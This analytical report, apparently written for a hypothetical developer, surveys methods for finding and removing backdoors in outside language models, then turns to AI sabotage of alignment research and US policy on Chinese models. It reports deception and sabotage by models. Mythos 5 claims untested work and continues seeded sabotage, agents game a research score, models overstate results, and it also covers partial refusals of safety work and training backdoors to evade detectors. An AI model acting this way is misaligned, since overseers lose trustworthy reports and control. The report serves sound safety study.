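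The search often failed because the models had become easy to *jailbreak*, meaning that many phrases could get past their safeguards. In one Qwen model, so many random strings worked that the real trigger ranked 345th. The team also tried using the model's own calculations to improve a string step by step, but this never found a planted trigger because it kept finding jailbreaks instead. The team removed most of these false leads by also measuring how each string affects the weights responsible for the behaviour.

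Some triggers are defined by meaning rather than by a particular string. One group of ToxScreen models turned negative whenever the conversation concerned a certain public figure, whatever words the user chose. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers, such as any indication that the year is 2028, by working backwards from a known harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

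### Reading the model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that takes them as input. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built probes for the Sleeper Agents models and described the probes in *Probes catch sleeper agents*.

They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then the same question with the answer "no", and recorded the activations at the last token each time. Subtracting one list of numbers from the other gives a direction. To check a new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), they calculated

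score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · (*h*_yes − *h*_no).

A high score meant the model was likely to misbehave. A random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random prompt that didn't more than 99% of the time. The researchers had used no information about the trigger or about what the model would do.

The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% on the same measure, so the backdoor must have changed the activations a great deal. Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoor might have made the change so large.

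A probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt containing it arrives, so Northfield would have to run the probe on every answer the grader scores. If the probe flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, Northfield would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer detector that uses internal signals other than activation patterns. It scored 98.7–99.2% on the same measure for a simple backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. It also perfectly separated triggered from ordinary prompts in a model that the researchers had designed to evade activation-based detectors.

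Recognising a triggered prompt is easier than controlling the model's response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into simpler features. The features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Because the researchers already knew the trigger, the study is better evidence about how backdoors work than about how to find one.

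### Comparing a model with another model

If a suspect model derives from an earlier one, Northfield can compare the two, and any behaviour found only in the later model must have come from changes made after the earlier one. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that the earlier model already had, and it isn't possible for a model trained from scratch.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get around the lack of an ancestor by making a substitute. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The team then gives both models 518 groups of ten new prompts. For each prompt *x*, they add up the differences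 between the two models' activations over all layers *l*:

*s*(*x*) = Σ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) − *h*′ₗ(*x*)‖.

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the substitute model did not learn. A variant that compares only the direction of the activations, not their size, often gave a clearer result.

One test backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. With the variant, a group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group about being obsessed with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An auditor who noticed both scores could guess the trigger without having used it.

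When the researchers supplied the triggers, the triggered prompts stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations in all eight backdoored models. A real auditor would have only prompts close to the trigger, which help little if the trigger is a random string. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of these close prompts. Some group will always rank first, even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the ranking means anything.

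The method also responds to hidden behaviors other than backdoors. Its signal was strong for a model trained to sandbag on multiple-choice tests, weaker for political censorship in Qwen2.5, and weaker still for censorship in DeepSeek. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

It may also catch backdoors that Microsoft's scanner misses. The scanner depends on the model having memorised training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in their own backdoored model.

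### Audits for a hidden behaviour

An auditor can question a model, follow up on odd answers, and form a theory about its hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do this with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours and usually did not disclose it. Some of these behaviours should worry a frontier developer. One model hid messages in its output only when it believed it was producing training data, and another wrote exploitable reward functions, the programs that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

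The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that there was something to find but not what it was. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

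Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its text. The researchers had trained some models especially hard not to confess, and in the most difficult group, average success was 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat in that group by more than about two percentage points.

The audits did better on one behaviour that resembles targeting a particular customer. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model repeatedly wrote messages from invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how it treated people from other companies.

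These success rates are generous in one respect, because a real auditor who offered ten theories would still have to work out which was correct. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

Sandbagging may be particularly hard to detect through conversation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that human auditing teams could not identify the sandbagging models from the models' answers alone.

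### Which methods need the weights

Northfield could use all of these methods on its downloaded grader but only a few on its rival's coding agent.

| Method | Can a customer use it on a hosted model? | What the testers knew in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Random test prompts | Yes | Which failures to count |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour, though the final check suited the type of behaviour |
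| Trying a list of candidate triggers | In principle, with about 3.6 million requests for a search like ToxScreen's | The harmful behaviour and the trigger's position |
| Activation probe | No, unless the vendor runs it | Nothing about the trigger or the behaviour |
| Comparison with a substitute model | No | Nothing in the training step, but a few test groups were close to the triggers |
| Audit by an AI agent | Yes for chat, but the best tools need control over the raw text the model receives | That a hidden behaviour existed |

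Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can inspect its weights and publish what they find, so Northfield doesn't have to do all the checking itself. This advantage partly offsets the risk of using a model from an unfamiliar maker. A hosted vendor could run the same tests on its own model, but Northfield would then be relying on the company whose model it wanted to check.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

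Northfield could instead skip the search and treat the grader as if it had a backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, found existing defences largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. Some later results are better. Matsuoka describes targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its activations. In the models tested, it improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

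Another approach is to get the model to output the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), researchers trained poisoned models to output their own triggers, then used those outputs to train the backdoors away. Across five kinds of backdoor, the attacks' success rate fell by about 73% on average, which would leave many attacks working.

Deleting parts of a model weakens some backdoors and strengthens others. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) from models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. The backdoor's average success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when the team deleted 90% of the components from models with a backdoor that made answers negative, that backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while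 the models' general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

Researchers usually measure how well a backdoor has been removed by how often triggered prompts still produce the harmful behaviour and how much ability the model has lost. Hirundo, which altered Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, similarly checked whether the gaps in code security had closed. These measures can miss a backdoor that is only partly gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used agents trained to output a set phrase when they recognised the trigger. The phrase showed whether an agent had stopped recognising the trigger or still recognised it but no longer took the harmful action. Testers could not use this method on an attacker's backdoor, because it would not include such a phrase.

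### Would these methods catch a capable attacker?

Researchers planted the backdoors in these tests themselves, mostly with short, cheap fine-tuning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that such models are unrealistic. The models they backdoored became easier to jailbreak, and scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to ten percentage points. A careful developer would probably have rejected these models, so the backdoors that matter are the ones without such obvious side effects.

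A model's maker could also plant a backdoor during pretraining, which might make it harder to distinguish from the model's normal workings. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been given language-switching triggers during pretraining. The triggers relied partly on the same attention heads that normally control the output language, so a detector that looks for separate, unusual components might miss them. By contrast, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier version of the ToxScreen work, found that the backdoors in its fine-tuned models had activation patterns consistently different from those for the same kind of bad behaviour without a trigger.

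An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to evade it. Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoors less conspicuous this way, and the results depended on the behaviour. A backdoor that made answers negative still worked on 79–93% of triggered prompts in two small models. One that switched off refusals mostly failed, and the same training badly damaged an 8-billion-weight model. The team measured whether the backdoors worked, but not how well they would have evaded each detector.

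Haselhorst and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a model must recognise a trigger before responding to it, and that this recognition shows up in its activations. When they trained the Harry Potter model to evade their method, its backdoor worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. In *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a discussion of the work, they say that linear probes, by contrast, "get fooled faster than you can even watch".

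Their figures make this less reassuring. In the version where the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter prompts had dropped from first to 31st of the 518 groups, where an auditor could easily overlook them. An attacker might be content with a backdoor that works half the time. But this one also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it. The researchers tried evasion on only this backdoor.

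The researchers also disagree about whether testers must know what harm they are looking for. Hughes and colleagues think they must, because a model has many harmless habits that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish. Comparing two models partly answers this objection, since both would reply in Spanish and the prompt would not stand out. But a person still has to judge which of the remaining differences are harmful, and a difference on prompts about training code might look innocent.

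Mathematical results don't settle whether testing or inspection can find a hidden backdoor. When the tester has the model's weights, the theorem that some backdoors are undetectable applies only to simple models. Proofs that a model will behave as specified cover only toy language models and are quite weak, according to *What progress have we made on automated auditing*.

With an open-weight model, the defender gains an advantage over time because the attacker has to finish the backdoor before release, without knowing which detectors people will invent later. Northfield can scan its stored copy of the grader again whenever a better detector appears, though by then the grader may already have shaped several of Northfield's models.

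## What follows for automating alignment research?

Northfield could have an outside model design a safety experiment, run it and judge the result. If the outside model did any of this badly, Northfield might release a dangerous model that appeared to have passed its tests. AI agents now do much of the engineering in AI research but are unreliable at the rest of the work. Tests have found little sign that they sabotage safety research on their own initiative, although their ordinary mistakes are common enough to hide occasional sabotage. An outside model is probably most useful for checking another model's work, because it may not have the same flaws, though models from different makers still make many of the same mistakes.

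### How much AI research AI now does

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't show what share of all research the agents could do.

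OpenAI had published an earlier account in September. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote a separate post at the same time about the dangers of faster progress. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules.

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic believes that AI makes its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. In June, it noted that most of the gain was in engineering, with much less in research judgement.

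Anthropic also tests whether models can find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. The strongest internal model at the time, Model 2, scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

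Developers' own measurements need checking too. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised a staff survey on automated research. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before that point.

One independent measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's estimates, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model still fails half of the tasks at that length. Research also involves many kinds of work. Epoch AI divides it into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one.

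Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

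*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test on two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each paper's central question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

In Epoch AI's test, both models overstated their results in their write-ups. For a developer that automates alignment research, this is more worrying than the low scores. Failed experiments waste money, and a confident summary of one may also persuade someone that a safety method works.

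### Ordinary mistakes and sabotage

Anthropic has published examples of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, making mistakes in the company's own work. The model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not. In another case it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic lists this case with the other errors, although it looks like sabotage. Its monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions, and the worst behaviour it did find mostly involved getting around restrictions to finish a task.

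Serious errors also happen without any misbehaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic found a bug that had affected every past run of one of its tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The test had run on several types of processor, and the type affected the score. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 22 to 36 while Opus 4.6's stayed at about 30, reversing the two models' ranking. A saboteur might want to cause this kind of error, but here the cause was apparently an uncontrolled hardware setting.

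Suppose Northfield tries to catch a saboteur by counting failures. An honest agent fails 54% of its tasks, as in OpenAI's October figures. A second agent is just as capable but secretly spoils one in every hundred tasks it would have completed, so it fails 54.46% of the time. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks Northfield needs from each agent is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

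The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This gives about 180,000 tasks per agent. If the honest agent failed only 2% of its tasks, about 4,000 would be enough, so sabotage would be easier to notice with more reliable agents. A person who read the spoiled work might catch the sabotage much sooner, but counting failures would never reveal sabotage in a task that appeared to succeed.

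Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 distinguishes two ways a model could undermine safety research. One is *diffuse sandbagging*, in which the model often works a little worse than it could, for example by writing slow code or exploring unpromising ideas. Each act is simple, but the model would have to do this very often to cause a catastrophe. The other is *targeted sabotage*, such as tampering with a few important experiments so that they give the opposite result. This takes fewer actions, but the model has to pick the right experiments and avoid being caught.

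Anthropic thought sandbagging by Opus 4.6 was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or build a particular safeguard. A fourfold delay could still do a great deal of harm, since a one-week job would take a month. The company was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for research areas where the model did unusually badly, because the areas differ so much in difficulty. It relied mainly on evidence that the model was not inclined to sandbag.

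### Anthropic's ratings of the risk to other developers

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could undermine research at other companies, which is the danger Northfield would face if it used Claude. It has listed this pathway to harm since its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025). It gives reasons to expect little harm from each pathway and rates each reason as weak, moderate or strong. Two of the three ratings for this pathway changed between February and June 2026.

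| Reason to expect little harm | February (Opus 4.6) | June (Mythos 5 and Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Someone would probably notice | Moderate | Weak |
| Other frontier developers make limited use of the model | Weak | Moderate |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) does not assess this pathway because the model it covers, Mythos Preview, was not on general release.

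The second rating seems to have fallen because Anthropic graded the same argument more strictly, not because it had new evidence. In both February and June, Anthropic said it could monitor other companies' use much less closely than its own. It added that those companies would probably notice steps towards serious harm, because the model would reveal its plans in its written reasoning or do something clumsy. It called the chance of detection "fairly good" in February and detection "fairly likely" in June.

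The third rating has a clearer explanation. Anthropic's terms already banned rivals from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company conceded in February that privacy limited how well it could enforce the ban. By June it had added the Fable 5 safeguard, which blocks requests for help with frontier development or sends them to an Opus model. Anthropic argued that this gives rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important research.

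That argument is only partly convincing. A rival that accepts the fallback to Opus still depends on an Anthropic model, though a weaker one. The ban hasn't stopped rivals from using Anthropic's models either. Anthropic expected some frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, and Meta was paying it hundreds of millions of dollars a month over the summer of 2026. Much of that spending may have been for ordinary product code, which carries far less of this risk than training code.

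The first rating matters most to Northfield, because it can't monitor its own use as Anthropic can and doesn't control the safeguard. Anthropic based its view of how Claude would behave at other developers on "a few very lightweight assessments". Its models tended to speak more favorably of Anthropic and its leaders than of other developers, but the company judged that this didn't show a tendency to undermine rivals. The ratings also cover only what Claude might do because of its own misalignment, so Northfield couldn't use such a rating to find out whether a vendor had decided to weaken its model's answers, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5.

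### The August assessment

In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These labels are imprecise. The June system card rates the same risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, and thezvi points out that the August report retroactively changed February's rating to "low".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from other organisations' use of the company's models as "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". This claim covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about and misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic argues that outsiders use its models less, and more cautiously, than its own staff do. That may be true of most customers, but probably not of Meta, whose staff competed to use the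 most tokens.

thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour even inside the company. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a large review that it began after similar events at OpenAI. thezvi thinks the current risk is at least "low" and leans towards calling it "medium".

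METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report, but the review adds little independent evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

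Anthropic was blunter with investors, warning in the filing for its share offering that models used for coding, research and safety evaluations could conceal misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). Companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, so although the warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, it doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

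### Do models sabotage safety research?

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5 before its release, and Anthropic published the results in the system card. The institute set the model up as a research agent inside an AI company and gave it safety research to do. In the first test, nobody prompted it to misbehave, and it never compromised the research.

In the second test, the institute wrote a partial record of the agent's work, in which the model appeared to have already started compromising the research, and had the model carry on from there. The model could continue the sabotage, stop, or correct it. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, far more often than three earlier Claude models.

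| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning did not match its output, where it continued | Partly refused to help with safety research | Told real use from an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% | 7.2% | 84% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% | 14.6% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% | 15.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% | 18.1% | 60% |

The second column covers cases where the record given to the model included written reasoning. The institute treated a mismatch between reasoning and output as a sign that the model was hiding what it was doing. The figures for the older models probably rest on few cases, because those models rarely continued the sabotage.

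The 14% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 commits sabotage, because the institute supplied the first bad steps. A model that would never start sabotaging research would not end up in this position. Anthropic raised this objection and did not consider the result actively dangerous.

The institute agreed that models may never encounter such records in real use, but gave several reasons to take the result seriously. A small misaligned act could grow into a larger one, or a model could start on something before the user's intent was clear. One misaligned copy of a model could also pass its work to other copies, which might continue it. This could realistically happen at a company like Northfield, where an agent often picks up another agent's unfinished work and notes. If the first agent came from a different vendor, the second would be continuing steps it would never have taken itself.

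The first test's clean result is less reassuring because the institute couldn't rule out that a model had recognised the test and behaved well without writing down why. Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but when shown pairs of records, one from real use and one imitation, it picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All of the models could also reliably recognise the sabotage tests when asked, partly because the tests involved higher stakes than ordinary work.

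Partial refusals matter too. A model that does only part of a safety task because the task resembles something harmful slows the research, even if it has no hidden aims. Mythos 5 did this about half as often as the earlier models.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also saw sabotage in simulations, where frontier models working as agents covertly changed code in some cases and mislabeled transcripts to influence later events in others. If such labels became training data, they would alter the next model without leaving any suspicious text, much as a biased grader would. The researchers built these high-stakes scenarios to bring out failures, so the cases show what models can do under pressure but not how often they do it.

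Later models may be harder to catch. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected, which the company called "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. The finding weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for confidence about other developers, that they would see a model's intentions in its reasoning.

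### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

AI already helps with many small parts of alignment research. Agents have searched for hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered, and an automated search produced thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with harmful side effects. In both projects, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

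The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. Ideally the strong model would do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The agents' score was the share of this gap that they closed:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

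Human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days. In the example above, these scores would mean accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

The result is impressive but limited. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on new coding problems. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The original experiments used two small Qwen models, and a method that works on those may not work on a much larger model. Developers take this risk whenever they use someone else's small model in place of their own.

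Some agents also cheated. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and trained the student to choose that answer. In a coding task, an agent that was supposed to predict whether code worked ran the code instead. Anthropic caught these cases and disqualified them. Both agents were trying to raise a score and found an easier way to do it, which doesn't require hostility to safety research.

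Anthropic chose this problem because a computer could score every attempt. Most questions about whether an AI system is safe have no such score.

### Are alignment results harder to check?

Others can test a claim that a model has become better at programming by giving it new programming tasks and counting how many of its programs work. Safety claims, however, are often about situations nobody has tested yet, including ones where the model has real power and a strong reason to deceive. Once such a situation occurs, it may be too late to correct a mistake. Experts also disagree about what counts as good evidence of safety.

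Negative results add to the problem, because the mistakes behind them are easier to miss in safety research. When Northfield's agent makes a mistake while testing a new training method, the method usually fails to work and someone investigates, but when it makes a mistake while looking for a dangerous behaviour, it finds nothing, which looks like evidence that the behaviour is absent.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Northfield's new model has a particular hidden flaw, and that a properly run test would find the flaw 80% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of the flaw falls to about 2%. If there is also a 20% chance that the agent ran the test so badly that it could never find anything, the chance after a clean result is nearly 4%. Northfield could check how good the agent is by having it test a model with a known flaw, although finding one flaw doesn't guarantee that the agent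 would find another.

Training makes this harder. A developer might reward an AI that does research whenever people find its safety arguments convincing. If people can't reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, the AI will learn to make persuasive arguments, whether or not they are correct.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) replies to this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He separates empirical alignment research, such as running experiments on real models, from conceptual research, such as working out whether a whole plan for controlling advanced AI makes sense. People can check much of the empirical work like other science, by repeating experiments and testing predictions. Conceptual work is harder to check because often no experiment can settle a disagreement.

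Carlsmith suggests beginning with empirical work. Automated researchers could produce better tools for examining models and for helping people evaluate arguments, and people could then use these tools to check more conceptual research. He also points out that people can judge research by how the AI produced it as well as by reading it. This includes looking at how the AI was trained and how it behaves on questions whose answers they can check.

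His reply is strongest against the claim that alignment research can't be checked at all. The experiment with nine copies of Claude partly supports him, since Anthropic detected the cheating and found that the method did not carry over to a larger model. But it also shows how much work remains after an agent gets a high score. Someone had to notice that the score sometimes measured the wrong thing, and to pay for a test at a realistic scale.

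Carlsmith accepts that the problem is much worse if the AI is deliberately trying to mislead people. A saboteur can put its errors where nobody is likely to look, while an honest but mediocre researcher makes mistakes more or less at random, and repeating an experiment will catch many of them.

His second kind of check is also harder to apply to an outside model. Northfield usually can't find out how the maker trained the model, so it would have to judge the research almost entirely by the results. This is a reason to give an outside model work that someone can repeat.

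### An outside model as a second reviewer

Anthropic's arrangements show why an outside reviewer could be valuable. Claude writes most of the company's new production code. thezvi reports that a Claude model, Opus 4.8, reviews proposed changes to that code, and infers that people no longer do most of the code reviews. If Claude models share a blind spot, the reviewer will tend to miss the mistakes that the writer is most likely to make. Models used as graders also tend to favour their own writing, which is another reason for Northfield not to have its model review its own work.

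How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. Suppose that each misses a fraction *m* of serious errors, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss an error is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches a little under half of what the first one missed. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

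Real models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

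This is a problem for a developer that hopes to check one frontier model's work with another. The best reviewers are probably also the most likely to share the first model's mistakes, while a weaker model whose errors differ more may not be capable enough to review the work. These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often two models miss the same bug in an alignment experiment. The overlap could be higher or lower in that setting.

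Northfield can directly estimate how often both models miss the same error by collecting research errors that people have already found, asking both models to review the work, and counting the errors that both miss. The estimate would cover only the kinds of error in the collection. Two models that had learned to ignore the same rare flaw would still look independent if the collection had no example of it.

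Models with different brand names may not be independent. They could share an open-weight base, one could have been trained on the other's outputs, or both could have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

If Northfield used a rival's hosted model to review its safety experiments, that model might differ from Northfield's own in useful ways. But the rival would see the experiments, and the model's safeguards against helping competitors might block the review. An open-weight model run on Northfield's own machines avoids both problems but could contain a backdoor.

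A flawed reviewer usually does less damage than a flawed researcher. If the outside model only comments on finished work, it can miss an error or waste time with a false alarm, but it can't alter the experiment. However, people may check less carefully because they think the reviewer has already done so. Suppose Northfield's staff caught 80% of errors before it started using the reviewer, leaving 20%. If the reviewer now catches half of the errors and staff catch only half of the rest, 25% will remain.

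## Should developers restrict models by country, by vendor or by use?

For a frontier developer deciding which outside models to restrict, the job a model does is a better guide than the country that made it, although most proposals start from country. A Chinese model that summarises support calls has almost no influence on later models, far less than an American model that writes training code. Country still matters, mainly because a government may have power over the maker, but a ban on Chinese models would leave most of the other risks in place.

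### The House committees' investigation

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, produced it jointly.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes a seven-month investigation. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, and read internal evaluation records. They examined where the models came from, how their makers had trained them, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

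Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies said about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

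The committees' first four findings are about the market. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, and the Chinese government of using open releases to make other countries dependent.

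The fifth finding, which matters most to Northfield, is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is equally true of American models, since a backdoor can pass ordinary tests whoever planted it. The committees' evidence that Chinese models are worse in this respect includes the studies of insecure code, which found fairly small or poorly documented effects.

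Other evidence for the fifth finding concerns misuse. The US standards institute NIST and an American developer judged that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is a good reason to worry about criminals with a copy of the model, but it doesn't show that the model would sabotage a developer who used it as a grader.

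The committees make 12 recommendations, including a group headed "Know What Is Running". They want a standard for recording a model's provenance and an AI bill of materials. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and support American open-weight ones.

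An inventory is useful whatever one thinks of the bans, but only if suppliers fill it in honestly.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are even harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products. But DoorDash's answers suggest that models are much easier to replace than network equipment. The company estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A frontier developer is in a worse position than DoorDash, because it can delete a grader quickly but will still have the model that the grader helped to train.

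### Public, private and classified evidence

Much of the report's evidence is public, but outsiders can't check all of it.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model | Cursor's technical report and press coverage | Anyone |
| Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models widely | Company documents, written answers and briefings | Mostly the committees and the companies |
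| Six Chinese developers ran large distillation campaigns | The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI | Anyone can read the advisory, but not necessarily the intelligence behind it |
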